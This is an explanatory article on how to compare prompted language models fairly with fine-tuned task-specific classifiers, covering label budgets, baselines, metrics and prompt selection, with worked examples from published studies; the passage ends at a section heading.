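# Comparing prompted general-purpose language models fairly with fine-tuned task-specific models

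## Prompted models and fine-tuned models

Text classification assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam. Many classification systems start from a pretrained language model, a neural network already trained on a large body of general text. The two common ways to apply such a model to a particular task are to prompt it, by describing the task in its input without changing the model itself, and to fine-tune it, by training it further on examples that people have labelled with the right class. Researchers and companies often score a prompted model and a fine-tuned model on the same test and conclude that one approach is better. Whether the scores support that conclusion depends a good deal on how each system was built.

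The example here is an invented company that wants to sort customer messages into five classes: billing, delivery, returns, technical faults and cancellations. The message "I was charged twice in March" belongs under billing.

### Pretraining

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's output for a given input depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model predicts missing tokens in ordinary text. The correct tokens are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. After each batch of predictions, the training program changes the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more probable.

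A language model can learn by predicting a missing token at the end of a passage or in the middle. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses the term full language modelling for predicting the next token from the preceding ones. The GPT models are trained on this task. In masked language modelling, the model predicts tokens hidden throughout the text, using the words on both sides. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018) was trained this way on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with 15% of the tokens selected for prediction.

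The difference affects how people can use the resulting model. BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into vectors, one list of numbers per token, and does not naturally write a reply. A next-token model can continue any text, including text that ends in a question, so it suits prompting. It is also usually far larger. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million weights. By 2025 the leading models had upwards of a trillion weights and were pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

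Most models that companies sell access to have had further training after pretraining. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (Naveed, Khan and colleagues, 2023) describes the main step, instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on many tasks phrased as plain-language instructions with correct outputs. Instruction tuning makes a model much better at tasks that come with a description and no examples, including some that the developers held out of the training. So a "prompted" model is one whose weights the user leaves unchanged for the task at hand, even if its developers changed them after pretraining.

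### Fine-tuning

Devlin and colleagues' recipe for fine-tuning a small encoder is still a good picture of how the method works. The program puts a special marker at the start of each message, and the encoder computes a vector of 768 numbers at that position, which stands for the message as a whole. The engineer adds a classification layer on top, with one row of 768 weights per class. For the company's five classes that makes 5 × 768 = 3,840 new weights. Multiplying the vector by each row gives five scores, $z_1$ to $z_5$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

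$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability. During training, each labelled message yields a loss, −log *p* for the correct class. If "billing" is correct and gets a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51; at 0.9 it falls to 0.11. To reduce the loss, the program adjusts all 110 million weights along with the new layer, because the vector at the marker does not meaningfully summarize a text before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes much less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues say that any result in their paper can be reproduced in an hour or less on one of Google's Cloud TPU machines.

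Changing every weight of a large model is inconvenient because each task then needs its own full copy. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed a low-rank update instead. It freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product has the same shape as *W*, so that the layer computes with *W* + *BA*. For example, a 768 by 768 matrix holds 589,824 weights. With a rank of 8, *B* is 768 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 768, and together they hold 12,288. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the engineer can add *BA* into *W*, and the model runs as fast as before.

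Using LoRA on RoBERTa-base, a BERT-type model, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights and averaged 87.2 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. Full fine-tuning of all 125 million weights had scored 86.4. This lead is weaker evidence for LoRA's superiority than it appears, because the 86.4 comes from earlier publications and the whole lead comes from RTE, a task with only about 2,500 training examples. Without RTE, the two methods score about the same. In newer experiments by Thinking Machines, LoRA with carefully chosen settings learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded what the small matrices could store. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave very different structure in the weights, so models with equal scores can still differ.

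The fine-tuned model in a comparison with prompting may be a small encoder or a large next-token model with a low-rank update.

### Prompting

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model, here an instruction and the message to classify. The company might list the five classes as options A to E, quote the message and ask for one letter. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot text classification, uses a prompt of this kind, with an instruction to output exactly one letter and no punctuation or explanation. Zero-shot means that the prompt contains an instruction but no labelled examples of the task.

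The writer of a prompt decides how much it explains. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of documents in sixteen categories, includes three prompts that differ only in this respect. One gives only the category names, and another adds dictionary-style definitions. The third describes what the benchmark's annotators put into each category, for instance that "budget" covers check stubs and requests for campaign contributions, which a reader would not guess from the name. Changing only the wording of a prompt can also shift scores.

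The user can add demonstrations, labelled examples such as "Where is my parcel? → delivery", to the prompt before the message to classify. The model then continues the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) calls this in-context learning, or few-shot prompting. The "learning" happens while the model processes the prompt and doesn't change the weights, so each request has to include the demonstrations. The paper tested GPT-3, which accepted up to 2,048 tokens at a time, typically enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations.

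A program still has to turn the output into one of the five classes, often by searching the model's generated text for a label. In the RVL-CDIP audit, the program parsed each reply as JSON, a structured text format, and compared it with the sixteen category names, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. Replies that did not parse or named no category counted as errors. A prompted model can therefore lose points for the format of its answer, which cannot happen to a classifier with exactly one output per class. Many providers now let users enforce a format. In *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, Weisser and Lukassen (2026) tested whether models could spot customers who meant to leave. They required seven prompted models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, to return a probability in a fixed JSON structure.

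A prompted model can also classify a text without generating an answer. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program can use these probabilities to score the candidate labels and pick the highest. The probability of a label with several tokens is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which puts longer labels at a disadvantage. Suppose "billing" is one token with probability 0.2, while "technical fault" is three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The product for "technical fault" is 0.125, so "billing" wins. If the program corrects for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, "technical fault" scores 0.5 and wins. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes several such corrections, and *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not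 robust* (2024) reports that a model's answers vary with the method used to obtain them.

Single-letter options avoid the length problem, but variant spellings still split a label's probability. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition on detecting false statements about images, adds up the probabilities of "True", "true", "TRUE" and the same words with a leading space. Biderman and colleagues point out that many providers hide the probabilities. Outside testers then can't use any of these methods and have only the generated text.

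### Data splits and scores

People who build a classifier usually divide their labelled examples into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights in fine-tuning, or as a source of demonstrations for a prompt. They use the validation set, also called the development set, to choose between versions of the system. They keep the test set aside until those choices are made, then use it to get the score they report. Devlin and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned with four learning rates (the learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights) and kept whichever did best on each task's validation set. For prompting, Brown and colleagues tried several numbers of demonstrations on the validation set and ran the best one on the test set, where a task had both sets.

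Accuracy is the share of test examples that a system classifies correctly. It is easy to understand but can hide failure on a rare class. Suppose a test has 100 messages, 90 about billing and 10 about cancellations, and the system classifies 88 of the billing messages and 4 of the cancellations correctly. Its accuracy is 92%, although it misses 6 of the 10 cancellations.

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all the classes, so a class of 10 messages counts as much as a class of 90. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of the system's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's true members that the system finds.

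| Class | True members | Predicted | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 90 | 94 | 88 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Cancellation | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The macro-F1 is (0.96 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.73. A program that answered "billing" every time would reach 90% accuracy on this test but a macro-F1 of only 0.47. The better score depends on how much a missed cancellation costs the company, but the models should be compared on the same one. The averaging method alone can also change results. Biderman and colleagues note that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, averaging accuracy over 57 subjects instead of over all questions moves results by several percentage points.

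### How the comparison arose

In 2018 the standard way to use a pretrained model was to fine-tune it. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) presented OpenAI's GPT-2 and compared its zero-shot scores, obtained without any task training, with those of supervised systems, which are trained on labelled examples. On CoQA, a test of questions about a document, GPT-2 reached an F1 of 55 (F1 measures the overlap in words between the given answer and the right one). That matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 question-answer pairs. A supervised system built on BERT was already close to the human score of 89. The researchers also prompted GPT-2 for summaries by putting "TL;DR:" after a news article, but the results only just beat three sentences picked from the article at random. They judged GPT-2's zero-shot performance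 "far from use-able" in practice.

GPT-3 narrowed the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it averaged 71.8 with 32 demonstrations per task. That was higher than the 69.0 averaged by BERT-Large fine-tuned on 125,000 examples, but about 17 points below the best fine-tuned system, which averaged 89.0. GPT-3 also had about 500 times as many weights as BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues left fine-tuning GPT-3 itself to later work. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it in 2021, it performed significantly better than it had with few-shot prompting.

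Wang and colleagues observed that by 2022 most record-setting language models were published with only zero-shot and few-shot results. They give understandable reasons for this. Prompting requires no labelled training data, saves users from fine-tuning and deploying a separate model, and tests whether a model generalises to tasks it has not been trained on. However, many of the benchmarks dated from the earlier period, and their designers had expected every entrant to fine-tune on the accompanying training set.

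Fine-tuned classifiers are still used. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a handbook for engineers, says a specialised model takes 10 to 70 milliseconds to make a decision, while a large generative model takes half a second to five seconds. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found fine-tuned encoders competitive with prompted models, and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) raised that question as recently as November.

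### The invented test

The company described at the beginning runs its own comparison. An analyst sets aside 1,000 labelled messages as a test set, writes a prompt for a general-purpose model and fine-tunes a small encoder on other messages from the same inbox. The prompted model classifies 840 test messages correctly, an accuracy of 84%, and the fine-tuned model classifies 830 correctly, or 83%.

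The prompted model's ten-message lead could have come from a better model, the number of labels on each side, the number of prompts the analyst tried, something in the pretraining text, or luck. It is not enough to conclude that prompting works better or that the company can stop paying people to label messages.

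## What a comparison claims and which baselines it needs

People use scores like the company's to support three different claims: that prompting a model works better than fine-tuning it, or the reverse; that this company should use the prompted model for its inbox; and that the general-purpose model is more capable than the small encoder. The company's test mostly helps it choose a system, because the two systems it compared differ in both model and method.

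### What each claim requires

To compare prompting and fine-tuning as methods, a tester has to start both from the same weights, give them the same labelled examples and score them on the same test items. Mosbach and colleagues did this in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (2023).

A comparison meant to isolate the effect of fine-tuning can easily let other things vary too. Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, sorted software bug reports into four levels of severity. With a zero-shot prompt, the open models Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B reached macro-F1 scores of 0.305 and 0.321. After fine-tuning on 16,000 reports, the two model families scored between 0.48 and 0.53. However, the prompted versions were instruction-tuned, while the fine-tuned ones started from the plain pretrained weights, and the software and settings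 for generating answers also differed. Training probably explains much of the gap, given its size, but the researchers are right not to attribute all of it to training.

A comparison of systems can pit a huge model against a tiny one, or 10,000 labels against none, if those are the user's real options. Both systems need to face the same messages, and the user has to put the same price on their errors. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, did this for requests to an IT help desk. A correct routing cost 0, sending the ticket to a human sorter cost 1, and a wrong routing cost 5. If a classifier is right with probability *p*, automatic routing is worthwhile when

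$$5(1-p) \le 1, \quad \text{that is, } p \ge 0.8.$$

After Gupta corrected their confidence scores against real outcomes, seven of the eight prompted set-ups never reached that level of confidence, so they would have sent every ticket to a human. At these prices, they would have saved the help desk nothing, however accurate they were.

To support a claim about capability, a comparison needs more than one task and must give both models an equal chance to learn each one. On 1,000 of Gupta's tickets, fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 87.9%, while the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 47.7%. But DistilBERT had learned the eight categories from 33,486 labelled tickets, while Haiku was given 24 examples and no definitions, even for categories as vague as "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". Gupta says that this is not a pure comparison of capability.

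### From a higher score to "training is unnecessary"

In May 2026 OpenAI emailed developers that it was closing its fine-tuning service. It said that newer models follow instructions much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that fewer uses therefore require fine-tuning (quoted in Sawers, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*). The company with the inbox might reason the same way from its scores of 84% and 83%. Anyone who concludes from a higher prompted score that training on the task is unnecessary relies on six premises.

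1. The comparison counts all the labels used. If the analyst picked the prompt with the help of 300 labelled messages, somebody still had to label them.
2. Choosing the best result has not inflated the score. The highest of 20 noisy scores is partly luck.
3. The analyst tuned both sides with equal effort. A single training run on default settings is a weak opponent for a prompt that took a week to write.
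4. The test items were unseen. A model that met them in pretraining may be recalling the answers.
5. Prior practice on the task was equal, or the developers disclosed it. If they had already trained the model to sort customer messages, training may have been necessary after all, and somebody else paid for it.
6. The test set represents the data of use. Messages from March may not resemble those that arrive in December.

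The lead also has to be larger than chance would produce. Suppose the prompted model alone is right on 55 of the 1,000 messages, and the fine-tuned model alone is right on 45. McNemar's test, which uses only those 100 messages, gives a *p*-value of 0.37, so two equally good models would show a gap at least this large more than a third of the time.

Even if the premises hold and the lead is real, "unnecessary" is too strong. The company would know that, on its messages, prompting a large model beats training a small one, but not whether training the large model could raise the score to 90%.

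### The argument from a fine-tuned model's win

When the fine-tuned model wins, people tend to conclude that the task needs training. That conclusion also depends on the fine-tuned model's score not being inflated, both models getting equal effort, and the test set being representative. Kanatov and colleagues' training script evaluated CodeBERT, an encoder pretrained on code and text, on the test set after every pass through the training data and kept the best version, which could have inflated its score. The last version happened to be the best, so training for the same number of passes and keeping the last version would have given the same result.

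Comparisons often don't put equal effort into prompting and fine-tuning. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models trailed fine-tuned encoders on genre and topic, although they generally matched or beat a fine-tuned encoder on sentiment. The genre and topic labels depend on specific guidelines, so a fair prompt has to include them. *NEPSEE* (2026), a test of sentiment in Nepali, included the annotators' instructions in its prompts, and its prompted models matched fine-tuned encoders when there were three classes. The tasks differ, so the instructions may not be why prompted models did better there than on genre and topic.

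The number of labels matters here because it limits who can use the result. A company with 200 labelled tickets can learn very little from a win that used 33,486.

If a prompted model loses even though it saw the test items in pretraining or practised the task beforehand, the case for task-specific training is stronger. The trained model can gain an unfair advantage when the training and test sets overlap. In Kanatov and colleagues' data, 8% of the test reports duplicated a training report. Removing these duplicates lowered the scores of simple word-based classifiers by up to 0.031 and left the language models' scores almost unchanged.

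### Baselines without a language model

The company can interpret its 84% by running other systems on the same 1,000 messages, starting with the simplest. A majority-class baseline always answers with the most common class, like the program that answered "billing" every time. A system that beats this baseline has done more than exploit the class frequencies.

A prompted model can score below this baseline. The largest category in Gupta's data holds 13,617 of 47,837 tickets, so always predicting it would be right 28.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B with demonstrations scored only about 25.5%, partly because it often wrote a polite introduction and ran out of space before giving a label. Random guessing among the eight classes would score 12.5%, so a reader without the majority baseline could mistake 25.5% for modest success.

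The next baseline is logistic regression on word counts, which uses no pretrained model. A program turns each message into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase in the vocabulary. The usual weighting, TF-IDF, multiplies the number of times a word occurs in the message by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of training messages and *n* is how many of them contain the word. With 5,000 training messages, a word found in 50 of them gets a factor of 4.6, while one found in 4,500 gets 0.1. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each word and class and applies the softmax function, as the classification layer on an encoder does.

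Such classifiers still do well. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a Polish safety filter, found its task "largely lexical" after word counts came within about four points of a fine-tuned encoder. The gap varies a good deal between tasks:

| Study | Task | Measure | Best word-count model | Best fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | IT tickets, 8 classes | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.879 |
| Baszta | Safety of Polish text | Macro average | 0.868 | 0.911 |
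| Kanatov and colleagues | Bug severity, 4 classes | Macro-F1 | 0.489 | 0.518 |
| NEPSEE | Nepali sentiment, 3 classes | Macro-F1 | 0.766 | 0.877 |

Gupta's best word-count model was a support vector machine, which is a linear classifier, like logistic regression. Logistic regression scored 0.847. If the company's word-count model reached 82%, the prompted model's 84% would be little evidence that it understands language, since a model that only counts words would score almost as high. In the bug-severity study, all six word-count models beat both prompted models. Without the word-count results, a reader could have attributed the low prompted scores to the difficulty of the task.

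The baseline has to train on the same examples as the models it is compared with. In *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), word-count models beat a fine-tuned encoder by 89.9% to 84.2% across six tasks, but each word-count model had trained on its own task's examples, while the encoder had trained on a general mixture with no examples of one task. Word-count models also need a fair number of labeled examples. *Efficient Text Classification with Conformal In-Context Learning* (2025) uses this kind of classifier as its base model and notes that it performs worse when data is scarce or the classes are very uneven.

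### Logistic regression on embeddings

An embedding is a vector that a language model computes for a text. A logistic regression classifier that uses embeddings instead of word counts benefits from pretraining without any change to the language model's weights.

Buckmann and Hill (2025), in *Improving text classification*, tested this at the Bank of England on 17 tasks with two to four classes, including spam, irony and the tone of central bank statements. They wrapped each sentence in a short question and ran it through Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They then trained the regression on the 4,096 numbers from the last layer before the model predicts its next token. A penalty on large weights helps keep the regression from fitting noise when inputs far outnumber examples. They compared the results with those of zero-shot GPT-4, as it stood in late 2023.

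| System | Labels for training | Mean accuracy over 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, prompted | 0 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0 | 0.77 |
| Regression on Llama 2 embeddings | 10 | 0.69 |
| Regression on Llama 2 embeddings | 30 | 0.75 |
| Regression on Llama 2 embeddings | 100 | 0.80 |
| Regression on Llama 2 embeddings | 400 | 0.83 |

Llama's own answers scored 0.62, while a regression trained on 100 labels using the same frozen Llama weights scored 0.80. So a poor prompted score doesn't show that a model lacks the information to do a task.

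With 100 labels, the regression beat GPT-4 on average but was ahead on only 6 of the 17 tasks. Without two of those, spotting clickbait and judging attitudes to atheism, GPT-4 would have had the higher average. With more labels, the regression eventually overtook GPT-4 on all but four tasks. One exception was central banking, where the annotators had followed a detailed guide and GPT-4's question was too short to convey much of it. GPT-4 has long since been surpassed, so the result isn't direct evidence about the models of late 2026.

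Buckmann and Hill's point about validation has held up better. A company that only prompts still needs labels to measure how well prompting works. At an observed accuracy of 75%, the 95% confidence interval is 18 points wide with 100 test labels and 11 points wide with 250. By the time the company can trust the prompted score, it has enough labels to train the regression baseline. In simulations that used the same small pool of labels for training and testing, GPT-4 was the statistically clear winner on 3 tasks at some pool size, and the regression was the clear winner on 7 by the time the pool reached 400 labels.

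If the prompted model beats the regression, the company can conclude that a small pretrained model and a few labels would not have done as well.

### A fine-tuned encoder

The regression can only reweight the vectors the frozen model already produces. Fine-tuning an encoder changes the vectors themselves, and published comparisons usually test prompted models against fine-tuned encoders. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* compared three such encoders with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public benchmarks, measuring quality, speed and running cost. It prompted both general-purpose models with and without demonstrations, and Claude was the better of the two on all four benchmarks. The scores are macro-F1, and the costs are per million texts at January 2026 prices.

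| Benchmark | Training labels | Best encoder | Best prompted model | Encoder cost | Prompted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | $33 | $2,120 |
| SST-2, film-review phrases | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | $8 | $600 |
| AG News, news topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | $10 | $441 |
| DBPedia, types of entity | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | $7 | $752 |

The encoders' speed advantage is less consistent than their cost advantage. On the long IMDB reviews, GPT-4o had a median response time of 345 milliseconds, compared with 622 milliseconds for RoBERTa, the best encoder on that dataset, which ran on two virtual processors.

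The study concludes that encoders should be the default for this kind of work. That conclusion depends heavily on how a user weighs cost. The study's ranking formula divides F1 by cost and then penalises delay, so a program that guessed at random would rank first if it cost almost nothing to run. A user could instead compare the extra cost of a model with the errors it avoids. On IMDB, zero-shot GPT-4o classified 96.1% of reviews correctly and RoBERTa 94.8%. Over a million reviews, GPT-4o would make about 12,700 fewer mistakes for an extra $810, or roughly six cents for each mistake avoided. A business that loses more than that on each misrouted message should prefer GPT-4o if the models perform on its messages as they did on IMDB. On AG News the encoder is cheaper and more accurate, so the choice doesn't depend on the cost of an error.

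The costs exclude training and labelling, and labelling is likely to be the larger expense for a company that starts with an unlabelled inbox. The prompted models used one fixed template per benchmark. Each template named its benchmark, which might help a model pretrained on that data. These results are reasonable evidence about running costs, but weaker evidence that encoders classify better.

### The prompted model's own family

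If the company's large model beats its encoder, the reason could be prompting or the larger model. Fine-tuning a model from the same family as the prompted one separates these two explanations. Ideally, both start from the same checkpoint, as in comparisons of medical language models with the general models they came from.

In the bug-severity study, fine-tuned Llama 3 reached a macro-F1 of 0.526 and fine-tuned CodeBERT 0.518. The difference was too small to detect, although Llama is about sixty times larger and took about 27 times as long per report. Macro-F1 also hid differences that a user would care about. Fine-tuned Qwen scored lower than Llama overall but found 69% of the critical bugs, while Llama found 36%.

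### Default and tuned prompts

A comparison should include the prompted model at least twice, once with a plain first-attempt prompt and once with the best prompt the analyst could find using a stated number of labeled examples. The plain prompt shows how well the model performs with almost no work, and the difference between the two results shows how much searching for a better prompt helped. Without the tuned prompt, the fine-tuned model may win only because the plain prompt was badly written.

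The effect can be large enough to change the result of a comparison. In the cost study, adding one demonstration per class raised Claude's score on SST-2 from 91.8 to 94.4, which turned a clear loss to BERT into a tie. On AG News, demonstrations lowered Claude's score by almost a point. GPT-4 had only a zero-shot prompt for the 17 Bank of England tasks, so that study doesn't show how much a tuned prompt would have improved its scores.

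### Closed models

Outsiders can't always fine-tune the model they prompt. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create training jobs until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will happen on 14 January. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* still advises customers to compare a fine-tuned model with its original on held-out examples, but new customers can no longer do this with OpenAI's models.

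Fine-tuning is still available in other ways. Sawers reports that, as of May 2026, Google offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini and Amazon's Bedrock service offered it for Claude. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model.

A model being closed matters little for choosing a system, since a company can only pick from what is on sale, but it is a serious obstacle to a claim about methods. The best substitute is to prompt and fine-tune one open-weight model under matched conditions, and to report the closed model's prompted score beside the results. This estimates the effect of training on the open model, an effect that may not carry over to a stronger one. The closed model's prompted score is also limited evidence of its capability, because it shows only how the model performed with a particular prompt, and the model may do better after training.

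OpenAI's decision is not evidence that fine-tuning has stopped helping. Its email describes what customers need and what prompting costs, but reports no matched test of prompting against fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. His claim is about systems, and it could be true even if fine-tuning would still raise the newest models' scores.

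## Counting the labelled examples each side uses

A prompted model's high score can show that training was unnecessary only if the comparison counted every label used on both sides. Published comparisons often miss some. If the company's analyst uses 300 labelled messages to choose the best of ten prompts, and the chosen prompt contains no demonstrations, most people would call its score zero-shot even though the choice relied on those labels.

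A system's label budget is the number of labelled examples of the task that people used to build it, including any they used only to choose between prompts or settings. The analyst's prompted model has a budget of 300. The 1,000 test messages don't count toward the budget unless someone uses them to make such a choice.

### Three settings that share a name

*True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) distinguishes three situations that researchers call "few-shot learning", which differ in the labelled data the developer has. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the developer uses labelled data from other tasks to work out how the system should learn, then gives it a few examples of the new task. In tuned few-shot learning, the system learns from a few examples, but the developer also has a large validation set for the same task and uses it to choose the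 prompt and other settings. In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must use them to make every choice.

| Setting | What the company's analyst might have | Label budget |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-distribution | 20 labelled messages, plus labelled messages from other companies' inboxes | 20 |
| Tuned | 20 labelled messages in the prompt, plus 300 for choosing the prompt | 320 |
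| True | 20 labelled messages | 20 |

GPT-3's few-shot scores belong to the tuned setting, because Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations on validation data. Zero-shot scores can depend on far more labels. OpenAI's CLIP, a model that matches images with text, became known for its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Perez and colleagues found from the published code that CLIP's developers had tuned the prompts and class names on ImageNet's training set, which has 1.28 million examples. The developers attributed a 5% gain to tuning the prompts alone.

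Perez and colleagues propose that researchers compare tuned few-shot learning with ordinary supervised learning on the same total number of labels:

$$n = |D_{\text{train}}| + |D_{\text{val}}|$$

The first term counts the training examples or demonstrations, and the second counts the validation examples. In the tuned row of the table, the encoder would get 320 labels. Anyone who has 300 validation examples could train on them instead, so it makes little sense to leave them out of the count. Any validation set for the encoder has to come out of the same 320 labels.

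### Choosing a prompt from five examples

Perez and colleagues chose prompts using only five labelled examples, to test whether prompts do just as well without a validation set. If they did, the distinction between tuned and true few-shot learning would matter only for counting examples.

Cross-validation is one way to choose a prompt using five labelled examples. For each candidate prompt, a program includes four of the examples as demonstrations and records the probability *p* that the model assigns to the correct answer for the fifth. It repeats this until each example has been held out once, then averages −log *p*, the same loss that fine-tuning uses. The program selects the prompt with the lowest average. Accuracy would be a poor criterion because many prompts would tie when scored on only five right-or-wrong answers.

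The other method uses minimum description length, an idea from information theory. The model predicts the answer to the first example with no demonstrations, then the second after seeing the first, and so on, until it predicts the fifth after seeing four:

$$\text{MDL} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} -\log p(y_k \mid x_k, \text{examples } 1 \text{ to } k-1)$$

Here, $x_k$ is the text of example *k* and $y_k$ is its correct answer. With logarithms to base 2, −log *p* is the number of bits needed to encode an answer for someone who already has the model's predictions. A prompt with a low score compresses the answers well, which suggests it will also work on new examples. The order of demonstrations affects the predictions, so the researchers averaged both criteria over all 120 possible orders of the five examples.

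A single example can decide which prompt cross-validation selects. Suppose prompt A gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.2, while prompt B gives 0.6 every time. A's average loss is 0.48 and B's is 0.51, so A is selected. If A's last probability had been 0.1, its average loss would have been 0.62 and B would have been selected.

The experiment covered nine models, from a version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The main test was LAMA, a benchmark of factual knowledge in which a model completes sentences such as "The birthplace of Dante was". LAMA groups its facts into 41 relations, each with up to 16 candidate prompts. The researchers chose prompts using five examples, then compared them with the average candidate, which represents a random pick, and with the candidate that did best on held-out examples.

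The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate than the best ones. Both methods closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. Choosing a prompt this way also had a roughly 27% chance of lowering accuracy by about 13% compared with the average prompt. Extra computation didn't help. Using up to 40 examples didn't clearly help either, at least on models of up to 6.7 billion weights, the largest the researchers had the budget to test this way.

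The gap of 5 to 7 points probably overstates how much a real validation set would help, because the researchers identified the best prompt on the same examples they used to score it. LAMA also differs from a classification benchmark, since the model has to pick one word out of about 20,000. However, the results were similar on three classification tasks with only three or four candidate prompts each. On one of them, there was a 20% chance that choosing the prompt by cross-validation would lower the largest GPT-3's accuracy by 15%.

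All nine models date from before instruction tuning was common, and the wording of a prompt seems to matter less now. Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, tested typed decision models, which assign a probability to each answer in a fixed list and choose from them. On TypeSafe's Jev, one such model, adding a persona, politeness or capital letters changed accuracy by less than 2 points. Adding a one-line description of each option raised accuracy by 10.7 points on a dataset with vague option names and by 25 points on another with invented names, but did almost nothing where the names were already clear. A developer using a recent model may therefore need few labelled examples to choose between phrasings, but may still need some to find out what the classes mean.

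### Prompts without a validation set

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that developers don't have to find the best prompt. In their method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), the developer writes several patterns that turn a text into a fill-in-the-blank question. One pattern for the company might be "I was charged twice in March. Question: What is this message about? Answer: ___". The developer also picks a word to stand for each class. For each pattern, a program fine-tunes a separate model on the few labelled examples. Together, these models assign class probabilities to unlabelled texts, and the program trains a final classifier on those texts and probabilities. Because the models' predictions are combined, a single bad pattern can't do much damage.

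The researchers wrote 23 patterns for each of three datasets and trained on 10 or 100 labelled examples. PET's final classifier beat even the best individual pattern, and using four patterns worked nearly as well as using all 23. When the researchers added patterns made of random words, accuracy barely changed, even after the random patterns outnumbered the sensible ones.

They then entered PET in RAFT, a benchmark of 11 real-world tasks such as sorting banking queries and spotting adverse drug effects. RAFT provides 50 labels per task and no validation set, and its test labels are private, so entrants can't tune on extra data. PET's macro-F1 averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special expertise. PET came close to the human score on 7 of the 11 tasks.

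RAFT is good evidence that instructions can help when labels are scarce, but PET changes the model's weights, so by the definitions used here it is a fine-tuned model that uses prompts. GPT-3 was the frozen model. PET's final classifier also trained on the unlabelled test texts, which the rules allowed. Schick and Schütze had chosen the number of patterns and the learning rate in earlier experiments on other datasets, so their setup is closer to what Perez and colleagues call multi-distribution few-shot learning than to true few-shot learning. This distinction matters little to a company with 50 labels, because it would still need only those 50.

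RAFT therefore supports fine-tuning more than prompting a frozen model. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) later strengthened that case by training a small set of added weights with RAFT's standard prompts. It scored 75.8 on the benchmark, the first result above the human baseline.

### What a prompt is worth in labels

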